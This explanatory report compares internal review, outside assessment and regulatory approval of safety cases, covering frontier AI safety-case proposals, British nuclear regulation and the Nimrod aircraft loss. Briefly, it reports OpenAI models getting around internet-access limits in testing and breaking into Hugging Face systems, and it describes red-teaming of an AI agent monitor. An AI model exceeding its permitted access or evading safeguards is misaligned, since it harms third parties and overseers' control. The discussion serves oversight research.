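# Who judges a safety case: independent reviewers inside the developer and the regulator outside

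## What a safety case is and who can check it

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a major decision such as opening a plant, flying an aircraft or releasing an AI model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces its later spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed that a design was safe by following set rules, and critics argued that this gave them little reason to look for ways their own systems could fail.

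Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce harm, though most practitioners think they work. Critics worry about false assurance, because a sound case is hard to write and to review. Much therefore depends on who reviews the case. An internal reviewer is employed by the developer but did not write the case and works outside the line of management that wants it approved. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the developer. An outside assessor is independent of both the developer and the regulator. The choice among them now matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies.

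### One case in four parts

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and they illustrate the parts with a sketch for an imaginary AI model.

The objective is the standard the system must meet. In the sketch, the developer sets out to show that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

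The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. Here the model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts a member of staff. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and "scaffolding" (software around a model that helps it carry out tasks), and for some further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case.

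The argument links the evidence to the objective. The sketch uses an "inability argument" that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of certain capability red lines. The evidence consists of a report identifying the risks, the results of consulting experts on where the red lines should be, test results with the scripts that produced them, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much later enhancements could improve the model's abilities.

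In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe how an inability argument works. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists ways that users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can safely test whether a model can develop a bioweapon, so the team designs harmless "proxy tasks" that a model with the real ability should be able to do, such as answering more than half of a set of questions on the subject. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues expect red teams to miss some strategies, and they note that training on demonstrations can fail to reveal an ability that the model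 would use in another way. They therefore propose a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model also fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task.

This evidence is mostly test scores and expert opinion, none of which measures a probability of one in ten million. Getting from "the model failed these tasks" to "the annual risk is below 10⁻⁷" depends entirely on the argument, and reviewers have most reason to question that step. The figure is also unsettled. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch purely as an illustration, and Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over a period of deployment as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. For a one-year deployment, that is ten thousand times higher than 10⁻⁷.

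Inability arguments also go out of date as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to move on to other arguments, such as that safeguards contain the model or that it reliably behaves well, but warned that the methods for supporting those were much less mature. Developers already need these other arguments in some areas. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a failure of internal safeguards. A developer could hardly argue that such models are incapable of a cyberattack.

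Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, make a more basic criticism. They argue that AI researchers treat the safety case as a justification that a developer produces at release, when it should run from the first design decisions to the system's retirement. Aircraft are safe because of engineering choices made throughout development, and test flights confirm only part of that safety. A case put together at the end risks becoming what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. It also limits review, because a reviewer who first sees the case a week before launch can object to the wording but probably not to the design.

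### Four readers of the same case

Suppose a developer has finished the inability case above. Four readers could check it before or after release, and they would ask different questions and see different documents.

| Reader | What they would ask | What they would normally see |
|---|---|---|
| The authors, checking their own work | Do the figures match the test logs? Did we test the version we plan to release? | Everything, including drafts and abandoned tests |
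| Internal reviewer | Does failing these tasks imply a risk below one in ten million? What did the authors leave out? | The full case, test scripts and raw results, the model itself, and colleagues to question |
| Outside assessor | Do our own methods give the same results? Does the company do what it describes? | Whatever the contract allows, from remote use of the model to internal logs and staff |
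| Regulator | Does the case meet the law? What must the developer change, and by when? | What the developer must file, plus whatever the law lets the regulator demand |

The authors' own check is ordinary quality control. It can catch a wrong figure, but it does little to reveal a danger they never thought of.

For the next step, Buhl and colleagues propose that a designated team write the case, a separate internal team evaluate and approve it, and senior leadership then decide. They want developers to commit to deploying no future generation of models until its case has passed this review. They point to the Three Lines Model as a way to divide the work. In this common corporate risk management scheme, the staff who run an activity own its risks, a second group challenges them, and internal auditors check both. The reviewers judge whether the claims, if true, would establish the objective,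 and separately whether the evidence supports the claims, which can mean rerunning some of the tests. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar process with a red team in the reviewer's place. Both the red team and the decision-maker can reject the case and return it with comments.

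A company that sets up internal review has to trade independence against knowledge. An ethics board is more independent of the product than an internal safety team, but its members may have less time and less practical experience with the models. British nuclear operators have long faced the same problem in their internal peer review.

How much an outside assessor can find out depends on access. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside testing of frontier models has been done through a remote interface, so assessors could query the model but not inspect the company's monitoring or security. They argue for "embedded assessments", in which assessors work in the developer's offices with access much like an employee's. Access can still be limited on site, as when two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but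 could not query the model involved.

The industry and its critics differ on how much outsiders should do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, presents outside assessment as a complement to internal teams "where appropriate". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want it to be routine, with access to confidential material and a stated level of assurance, so that readers know how far the auditor relied on the company's word. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives their position some support. The reviewers found important gaps in Google DeepMind's case, though they attributed these more to the state of the field than to the company.

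A regulator can have the power to compel, which the other readers lack. In the nuclear industry, the regulator often comments on early drafts of the safety case. Its usual weakness is limited expertise. Buhl and colleagues think that an AI regulator might have to pay unusually high salaries to attract people who could judge a frontier safety case, and they advise decision-makers not to rely heavily on such cases until the reviewing body has built up its capacity.

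### Risk cases

All four readers start from a document written to persuade them. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that authors often omit important considerations and evaluators may not notice what is missing. They propose that a third-party red team write a "risk case", the best available argument that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator read it beside the safety case, in effect putting the AI system "on trial". They imagine several rounds of replies and in-person discussion, modeled on the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. The process would have public funding so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

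Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases have a poor record. Authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered them and rejected them. The original proposal, from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, was for risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. So AI researchers cannot cite the older industries as proof that risk cases work. This record is weaker evidence on whether a risk case would expose gaps in an AI developer's argument if the regulator read it alongside the safety case. That version seems to be largely untried, and someone would have to pay a second team of experts who know the system nearly as well as the first.

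### What makes a reader independent

Reviewers can be more or less independent of the developer. The engineering body IEEE divides independence in software checking into three parts, which NASA's *IV&V Overview* lists for the US space agency's own checking programme. Technical independence means that the checkers do their own work and rely on their own expertise. Managerial independence means that they answer to a separate organisation and choose what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget. NASA funds its programme from a central directorate, but individual projects may also pay for services directly, so even this programme is not completely independent financially.

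Auditors usually also check whether a reviewer has a personal or commercial stake in the outcome, in addition to these tests of work, reporting line and pay. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, forbid fees that depend on the result, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditor and developer. They would also limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client; other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the developer.

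A company can arrange for internal reviewers not to check their own work or report to the people whose work they check. Making them financially independent is harder, because the developer pays their salaries and many AI experts hold shares in AI companies. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues hold that internal audit alone cannot give outsiders credible assurance. European product law is more accepting of internal assessment. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer may in some cases use an accredited in-house body, provided that it only assesses conformity and is separate from the commercial, design and production departments. The two positions can be reconciled, because product inspectors often work from a published standard that leaves limited room for favouritism. Frontier AI has no agreed and detailed audit criteria, so the verdict depends more on the reviewer's judgement,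 and it matters more who pays the reviewer.

### From a filed declaration to approval beforehand

Regulators vary widely in how much they check before a product reaches the public. At the least strict end, a developer files its safety case but the regulator has no power to act on it. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim step for AI, so that officials can learn to read safety cases before they gain enforcement powers.

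Self-certification goes further, letting the developer declare that its product meets the requirements and proceed without prior approval, though it answers for the declaration later. US carmakers certify their vehicles this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) approves no vehicle in advance, and the law does not require the maker to run physical tests. NHTSA accepts certification based on computer simulations or engineering studies. It tests vehicles once they are on sale. According to its *OVSC Mission*, the agency has tested products since 1968, buying new vehicles from dealerships and sending them to contract laboratories. If a vehicle appears to fail, the agency investigates, and the maker can examine the vehicle and dispute the result. If the maker does not then announce a recall, the agency can make an initial finding of noncompliance, hold a public hearing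 and issue a final decision.

The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) lets legislators choose how much outside checking a product needs. For some products the manufacturer compiles a technical file with a risk analysis and signs a declaration, which the authorities may ask to see. For others, an accredited in-house body or a "notified body" (an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task) tests samples at random intervals before the goods go on sale. Under the strictest of these options, a notified body examines the design and must refuse a certificate, with detailed reasons, if the design falls short. The applicant must declare that it has not applied to another notified body at the same time, and each body tells the others about its refusals, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient examiner.

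That last option is a form of prior approval, in which nobody may sell or use the product until a regulator, or a body acting for it, has agreed. Nuclear plants are the standard example, since the regulator must accept the safety case before it grants a licence. Approval is harder to distinguish from self-certification under delegation, where a regulator authorises the developer's own staff to make findings on its behalf, as the US aviation authority did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

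Sampling works for cars because one vehicle represents thousands like it, the standard has a clear pass mark, and a recall can fix the others. It works much less well for the inability case above. It would be unacceptable to discover a false declaration only after an event that killed 1,000 people, and although a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, it cannot recall published weights. But prior approval is only as good as the regulator's judgment, and the ability to judge frontier AI is still scarce.

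### When a second check is worth having

How much a regulator adds to an internal reviewer depends on whether it finds the flaws the reviewer missed. In an invented example, a safety case contains 20 serious flaws. The internal reviewer finds 70% of them, or 14, and misses 6. The regulator finds 50%, or 10. If the regulator's misses are independent of the reviewer's, it catches half of the 6 on average, leaving 3. If it finds only flaws the reviewer had already found, all 6 remain. If its 10 finds include all 6, none remain.

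The regulator's overall success rate is 50% each time, but its success rate on the flaws the reviewer missed changes. If that rate is *q*, 6 × (1 − *q*) flaws remain. A regulator that finds only 6 of the 20 flaws does more good than one that finds the same 14 as the reviewer, if those 6 are the ones the reviewer missed.

The two readers are likely to miss the same dangers. They work from the same document, often with similar training, and simply reading it won't reveal a danger that was left out. A second reader can find omitted dangers by running new tests, interviewing the staff who operate the safeguards, or starting from a list of past accidents. NASA reports that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, although its best engineers had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives uncover such problems. In a smaller example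 from AI, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues, but it is not known how many others remained.

Overlap can also mislead checkers about how many flaws remain. If two checkers work independently, they can estimate the total number of flaws by multiplying their counts and dividing by the number they both found. Suppose a safety case has 20 flaws, of which the reviewer finds 14 and the regulator finds 10. If 7 of these are the same, the estimate is 20, which is correct. If the reviewer found all 10 that the regulator found, the estimate is 14, and both conclude that they have found every flaw, though 6 remain.

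The arithmetic holds only if someone repairs every flaw that a checker finds. Internal reviewers often depend on management to make the repairs. Some laws require the developer to write a remedial-action report, which lists what it has fixed or will fix and gives reasons for anything it declines to fix. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to write one, called an "audit implementation report", when an audit finds fault with them.

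## British nuclear sites: peer review inside the operator, assessment by the regulator

In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site must arrange for its own people to challenge its safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national nuclear safety regulator, can then examine a case itself, and it also inspects how well the company's reviewers do their work. Both the company and ONR publish the guides they work from, so outsiders can follow the process in some detail. A government-commissioned review concluded in 2025 that safety cases had grown too long and complex, and that operators should go back to writing them for their own use.

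### What the licence requires

An operator needs a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and the licence has numbered conditions. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Condition 14 requires "adequate arrangements" for producing and assessing safety cases, and condition 15 requires the same for reviewing them periodically. Condition 13 requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee and refer safety matters to it for advice. At least one member from outside the operator's operation must attend every meeting.

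Other conditions protect the quality of the checking. Condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that may affect safety, and ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, applies this to reviewers as well as authors. Condition 36 requires the operator to have enough staff and money to run the site safely, and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety. A company that wanted to shrink its review team would therefore have to put the change through those controls.

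These conditions mostly let the operator design its own arrangements, but it must satisfy ONR that they are adequate. ONR therefore inspects the operator's review process as well as the resulting safety cases.

Each safety case must show that the operator has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a duty that comes from general health and safety law. The operator weighs the money, time and trouble of a further precaution against the risk it would remove. The result depends on which precautions the operator considered, so a reviewer has to ask what alternatives it left out, not just compare the design with a list.

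### A new pump, from author to permission

If an operator wants to replace the pumps that cool a pond of spent fuel, five groups have a chance to catch a poor safety case before the new pumps run: the people who write the case and the staff who will use the pumps; the managers responsible for the plant; a peer reviewer; the nuclear safety committee; and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

The people writing the safety case work out what the pumps must do, what could go wrong and which safeguards deal with each fault. In its current guide, *Safety cases* (2026), ONR looks for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For example, the writers might claim that the fuel stays cool if one pump fails. They would argue that a second pump, on a separate power supply, can carry the whole load, and their evidence would include calculations and test records. ONR wants operators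 and maintenance staff to help draft the case, since a case written without them may not match the real plant. If the writers used artificial intelligence to draft text, construct arguments or carry out analysis, they should disclose this in the case.

The managers who will own the modification then check the case. They can ask safety advisers, in radiation protection for example, to help improve it before anyone formally challenges it. ONR distinguishes this advice from "independent challenge" because an adviser may be responsible for the project or have a stake in it. Inspectors look for a clear separation between the people who advise and the people who challenge, in different teams if necessary.

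The case then goes to a peer reviewer. ONR expects peer review of every new safety case and every modification that may affect nuclear safety, with more effort where the hazard is greater. Some operators call this step independent nuclear safety assessment. If the modification is significant enough, the case also goes to the nuclear safety committee, which advises the operator but leaves the decision to it.

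ONR does not assess every modification in depth. Condition 22 governs changes to existing plant, and an operator handles day-to-day changes through its own change-control process. Where ONR wants more control, it can set a hold point, which the project may not pass until ONR agrees. On a large new facility, ONR may want confidence in the design before construction begins, because a building's layout is hard to change once the concrete has set. ONR therefore approves selected steps in advance, and the operator's own reviewers provide the only independent check on many smaller ones.

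Once the operator has installed the pumps, its internal overseers may also have to agree before the pumps enter service. The operator must turn the safety case into operating limits, maintenance schedules, instructions and training. According to ONR, one typical symptom of a deficient safety case is that it describes safety measures the plant doesn't have.

### How a peer reviewer reads

The industry's manual for this work is the *UK Nuclear Industry Guide to Peer Review of Safety Cases*. The Safety Directors Forum, a voluntary body of senior nuclear executives, has a working group called the Peer Review Forum, which recently updated the guide. Under the guide, reviewers start by assuming that the proposed activity is not safe, and the safety case must convince them otherwise.

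Before reading the case, the reviewer lists the hazards it ought to cover. For the pond pumps, these might include a power cut, a leak, a blocked inlet, a maintenance error, and a heavy load falling into the pond during installation. The reviewer then checks whether the case covers them all. This is a practical way to address Leveson's worry about omissions. Someone who reads the case first is likely to adopt the authors' view of which hazards matter, and may then check the analysis of a power cut carefully without asking about the falling load.

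A satisfied reviewer records that they do "not object" to the proposal, and avoids saying they "agree" with it. This wording keeps responsibility with the managers who want to go ahead. A reviewer who had endorsed the decision would also have a reason to defend it later, even if new evidence called for reconsidering it.

Under the guide, the reviewer advises and cannot dictate. ONR takes the same position, and wants operators to make sure that line managers remain primarily responsible for safety. A manager could therefore proceed over a reviewer's objection. As a safeguard, the reviewer can take the objection higher, and the manager may have to explain the decision in writing.

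ONR defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. It identifies three such threats: direct management responsibility for the activity, a vested interest in it, and earlier involvement in developing the idea. An operator can easily end up with a reviewer who was involved earlier. For example, few people understand the cooling of spent fuel ponds well enough to review a case about it, and the project team may already have consulted the best of them. The industry's Peer Review Forum is now working mainly on the difficulty of finding, developing and keeping qualified reviewers.

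ONR allows reviewers to have other jobs if, as reviewers, they report to people who are not responsible for delivering the project. Its guide includes peer review among the features of independent challenge, but also uses it as an example of safety advice, which it describes as often not independent. An operator's statement that a case was peer reviewed therefore does not establish that the reviewer was independent. An inspector would need to know who the reviewer was, what else that person worked on and who managed them.

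### The operator's internal regulator

Peer reviewers judge particular documents. Most operators also need people who watch how the whole organisation behaves, a job the industry calls independent oversight or internal regulation. ONR normally expects an operator to have such a team, or another with similar capabilities.

According to the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), the oversight team's main purpose is to give directors assurance about the organisation's performance on safety, security and the environment. Directors should give the team a written mandate to go anywhere and look at anything, with any exclusions noted, and the chair, chief executive or relevant director should endorse it. The mandate covers the company's less independent checks, so the team can examine whether peer review itself works. A peer reviewer who reads a single case is badly placed to judge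 that.

ONR wants overseers to examine plant and paperwork, sometimes unannounced, and to investigate the causes of incidents. They should be able to take a concern to the top of the company and, if necessary, advise managers to halt an activity. They can also issue a letter of safety concern. ONR wants managers to answer such a letter formally and, if they decide not to act, to record why. This resembles a remedial-action report, except that managers send their answer to colleagues instead of a public authority. ONR also wants the board to see the actions arising from internal challenge and track them until they are complete.

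On paper, the overseers have more power before a plant starts than while it is running. ONR looks for arrangements under which they must agree before the operator releases the hold point for commissioning a new plant or returning an old one to service. Once the plant is running, they can only advise managers to stop it. This gives an operator a reason to settle awkward questions before starting up, but it leaves the overseers in a weaker position when a danger emerges during operation and stopping would be expensive.

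ONR expects internal reviewers to report to the most senior nuclear safety director and, through that person, to have direct access to the board. This puts the director in a good position to play down a problem. The Safety Directors Forum's guide partly addresses this by calling for ways to escalate a concern outside the team's own management chain. ONR also looks for non-executive directors who can commission independent advice, and it wants boards to make sure that a parent company or government agency does not undermine internal challenge.

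The law requires operators to have adequate arrangements, but none of this detail is legally binding. ONR writes its guide for inspectors and tells operators not to treat it as a set of legal requirements, and the Safety Directors Forum describes its own guide as a tool kit. An operator that organises its challenge differently has to show ONR how it satisfied itself that its approach was appropriate.

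### What ONR examines

Inspectors can assess a whole safety case or selected parts of it. Under ONR's safety case guide, they should not insist on any particular notation or document structure, and should concentrate on whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. The guide also lists symptoms of poor cases, based on previous experience. Some cases describe an ageing plant as though it were still in its original condition. Others rely on expert judgement that nobody has challenged hard enough, or defer problems to an action plan with no firm dates. In a "good news culture", authors assume that the plant is safe and play down what they do not know.

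ONR's inspectors also have nine numerical targets. The economist John Fingleton, who led the taskforce that reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, describes them in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). Each target has an upper figure, the Basic Safety Level, and a lower one, the Basic Safety Objective. A new facility should at least meet the upper figure, and ONR will consider shutting down or restricting an existing facility that exceeds it. Once risks fall below the lower figure, ONR does not consider further scrutiny a reasonable use of its resources, but the operator must still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable.

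The lower figure for people living near a site is the annual dose that would give a person a one-in-a-million risk of death. British policy treats that level of annual risk from work activities as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. In the standard model of radiation risk, each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying from a cancer it causes. Dividing 0.000001 by 0.05 gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

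This calculation gives reviewers an agreed way to convert a measurable quantity into a probability of death, which the earlier sketch of an AI safety case lacked. The conversion remains uncertain at such low doses, and the 0.02 figure covers only normal operation. To estimate the risk from an accident, the operator also has to judge how often equipment and people will fail, which is more open to dispute.

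Safety cases also need reassessment as plants age and standards change. Under condition 15, ONR normally expects a full periodic review at least every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current standards, inspects its condition, identifies shortfalls and decides whether it can run safely until the next review. ONR gives this indicative timetable for a high-hazard installation:

| When | What the operator does | What ONR does |
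|---|---|---|
| About 2 years before submission | Completes its plan for the review | May discuss the scope and its expectations |
| About 1 year before | Identifies significant improvements and starts work on them | Warns of problems it anticipates |
| At submission | Hands over the review and a progress report | May begin its own assessment |
| About 9 months after | Receives any findings | Supplies findings if it has assessed the review |
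| About 1 year after | Should usually have completed the necessary safety improvements, and confirms when it will address ONR's findings | Confirms its view and what it intends to do |
| About 3 years after | Confirms that it has finished the outstanding work, unless ONR has agreed otherwise | May publish a closing report |

If the review uncovers a major shortfall that compromises safety, ONR expects the operator to act at once. ONR should not usually need to use its formal powers when the review is open and the plans for repairs are credible. Inspectors should consider enforcement if the shortfall is significant or the response inadequate.

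ONR inspectors check the internal reviewers' number, competence and standing in the company, whom they report to, and whether they have access to the board. They look for evidence that managers have answered letters of concern, that the reviewers have a real part in releasing hold points, and that someone has confirmed that each repair solved the problem. They also check whether directors can explain how challenge works in their organisation.

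By the earlier tests of independence, ONR is separate from the operator in its work and management. It is less separate financially because it charges the industry to recover its costs, but an operator cannot escape an unwelcome finding by hiring a different regulator.

### Trusting the internal reviewers

ONR gives two reasons for its interest in internal challenge. Such challenge adds a barrier against bad decisions, and greater confidence in an operator's reviewers lets ONR direct its own effort to where it is more useful. Rachel Grant, ONR's director of strategy and corporate affairs, describes a wider policy of "risk informed and targeted engagements" in ONR's evidence to the taskforce, *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (Grant, 2025).

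An invented example shows the appeal and the danger of this reasoning. Two operators each produce a safety case with 20 serious flaws. The first operator's reviewers catch 18 and the second's catch 10, leaving 2 flaws in the first case and 10 in the second. ONR has time to examine only one case closely and would find half of the remaining flaws, which is 1 in the first case or 5 in the second. If ONR knows which operator has the weaker reviewers, it can choose that operator's case and find five times as many flaws. If it misjudges the reviewers and examines the first case, all 10 flaws remain in the second.

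The policy therefore depends on how well ONR can tell strong reviewers from weak ones. Staffing levels and reporting lines are easy to inspect, but the two sites in the example could have identical organisation charts. ONR's guide also covers completed actions, the behaviour of directors and periodic independent reviews of the challenge function. It does not include a count of the serious flaws inspectors find in cases that internal reviewers had passed, which would be the most direct measure of what those reviewers miss. To get that count, ONR would have to examine some cases in depth even at the operators it trusts most.

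The nuclear industry struggles to find and keep qualified people, so operators will sometimes use reviewers who are overstretched or too close to the project. ONR's list of symptoms suggests that weak cases get past internal checks, since inspectors will often first see a case after the operator has reviewed it. But the list gives no frequencies, and some of the faults may come from early drafts, so it is better evidence that ONR should keep sampling cases than of how often peer review fails.

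Fingleton found that some operators and regulators contract out much of their assessment work because safety cases have become so complicated. If both hire from the same small group of consultants, they are more likely to miss the same flaws.

### The complaint about paperwork

Fingleton's main criticism is that many operators write safety cases around what they think ONR will accept, when they should use them to satisfy themselves that they understand their plant and have controlled the risks. These operators add analysis and equipment because they expect this to take less effort than arguing with an inspector. Their safety cases grow longer and more technical as a result, which makes them harder for ONR to review and can hide the main hazards from the people who run the plant.

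The review gives examples from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British assessment. The spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative discussed would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the dispute had taken significant time and money. In another case, the designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by an amount equal to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility.

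These cases show that a regulator's challenge can be costly and mistaken, but they are weaker evidence about the value of regulatory assessment as a whole. Fingleton chose not to reference the evidence behind the case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, and readers therefore cannot check the details. A fair test would also count the occasions when ONR's questions exposed a real fault, but his chapters on regulatory structure and risk give no comparable account of these.

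ONR concedes part of the complaint. Grant acknowledges that operators do not often challenge its decisions, although it publishes procedures for doing so. Operators have apparently been reluctant to challenge the regulator, even though they insist on challenge inside their own organisations. Grant also reports that a study of ONR's culture by Alliance Manchester Business School praised its professionalism, expertise and independence but noted a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

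Fingleton's fifth recommendation is that operators and regulators reset safety cases to "eliminate duplication and embed simplicity". The cases should be shorter, and operators should once again write them as working documents for running the plant. He wanted this done by March 2026.

The recommendation goes further for defence sites, where Fingleton found several layers of reviewers re-examining the same technical data. He wants these sites to return to dividing the work among three lines, all separate from the regulator. The first line would do most of the technical review. The second would check that people had followed the process and would assess selected high-risk areas. The third, which would be independent, would check management and governance.

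This part of the plan conflicts with ONR's view that independent challenge should duplicate other barriers where the hazard justifies it, for the same reason that an engineer installs a second pump. Fingleton is right that little is gained when a second team repeats a calculation with the same data and assumptions. But a reviewer who starts from a separate list of hazards adds more than repetition, and a reform that also removed such reviews would save time but reduce safety. Having the later reviewers focus more on process also carries a known risk. The inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod aircraft criticised audits that examined the process of a safety case instead of its substance, and ONR reprints that criticism for its inspectors.

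### The government's answer and the case for an outside reader

The UK government accepted the review's recommendations in principle and set out its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026). It wants safety cases to be concise, practical statements that operators understand and own, and it objects to cases that consultancies write "to tick boxes for regulators". Government, operators and regulators were to explore other ways of demonstrating safety and agree a direction by the end of summer 2026. The industry would identify what makes its documents complex, propose corrections, and build the new practices into its safety documents by summer 2027. Defence sites would realign with the three-line model.

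ONR published its new safety case guide in June 2026, combining two older guides and cutting repetition. In it, ONR describes the operator as the owner and main user of a safety case, and warns against unnecessary complexity. ONR still expects operators to write their cases so that others, including ONR itself, can review them independently. It added expectations on the use of artificial intelligence, but otherwise made no fundamental change to the standards it expects.

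Those two aims are partly compatible. A shorter case with a clear argument is easier for a control-room supervisor to use and for an inspector to question. But the supervisor may never need the supporting evidence, such as the calculations behind an operating limit, while a reviewer who cannot see those calculations has to take the limit on trust. A layered set of documents, with a short main report and references to the detail, can serve both readers, and ONR describes such a structure in its guide.

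Grant argues that ONR's duty to provide independent assessment "remains central" while it supports new nuclear projects. The limits of internal review strengthen her argument. Peer reviewers can only advise, overseers depend on directors to back them, and the company that pays them also bears the cost of any delay. ONR can demand improvements when all of these people have backed down. Fingleton does not propose to remove that protection, and writes that ONR's safety decisions must stay free from outside intervention if the public and industry are to have confidence in the regulator.

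Fingleton does want ONR to have internal challengers. On important projects, a member of staff from outside the assessment team would question decisions that seemed too conservative. ONR already expects operators to have their decisions challenged internally, and doing the same itself could have shortened the argument over the fuel pool. As Fingleton describes the role, however, the challenger would have no duty to look for decisions that were too lenient. The challenger would start by suspecting that the safety demands are too high, whereas a peer reviewer at a nuclear site starts by assuming that the activity is unsafe.

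The government also plans to legislate so that ONR can take account of national security, climate and economic growth, while keeping British safety standards in line with international norms. Supporters can reasonably argue that delaying a power station also does harm, including pollution from the gas that Britain burns in the meantime. But the change would expose the regulator to some of the same pressure to deliver that operators must keep away from their internal reviewers.

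## The Nimrod aircraft: an independent check that failed

A peer reviewer at a British nuclear site should assume that an activity is unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise. The organisations that wrote and checked the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, instead assumed that it was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. They completed it in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated at the Defence Secretary's request. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

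### The fire

Haddon-Cave described the loss of XV230 in a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that no automatic extinguisher covered.

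A pipe called the cross-feed duct ran through that space. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, it carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. It passed through the bottom of the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment where leaking fuel could pool, close to fuel pipes with many couplings. The pipework reached about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely overflowed from another tank during refuelling and got into the bay. He thought a leaking coupling was the next most likely source.

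Enemy presence cut short the investigation of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so only the probable source of the fuel is known. This uncertainty does little to excuse the safety case, because the fuel ignited on the same duct in every explanation that Haddon-Cave considered viable.

### Author, owner and adviser

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes each organisation's role in the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry group that managed support for the aircraft, owned the case and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted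 as independent adviser and was therefore an outside assessor.

Choosing BAE Systems to write the safety case was a problem from the start, because the company had to judge its predecessors' designs. Those predecessors had made the three design decisions that created the danger: the original duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning pack that drew on it in about 1979, and permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989.

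BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The two groups overlap, and H73, the fire hazard from the cross-feed duct, was in both.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave added that the work had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

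### A hazard misjudged four times

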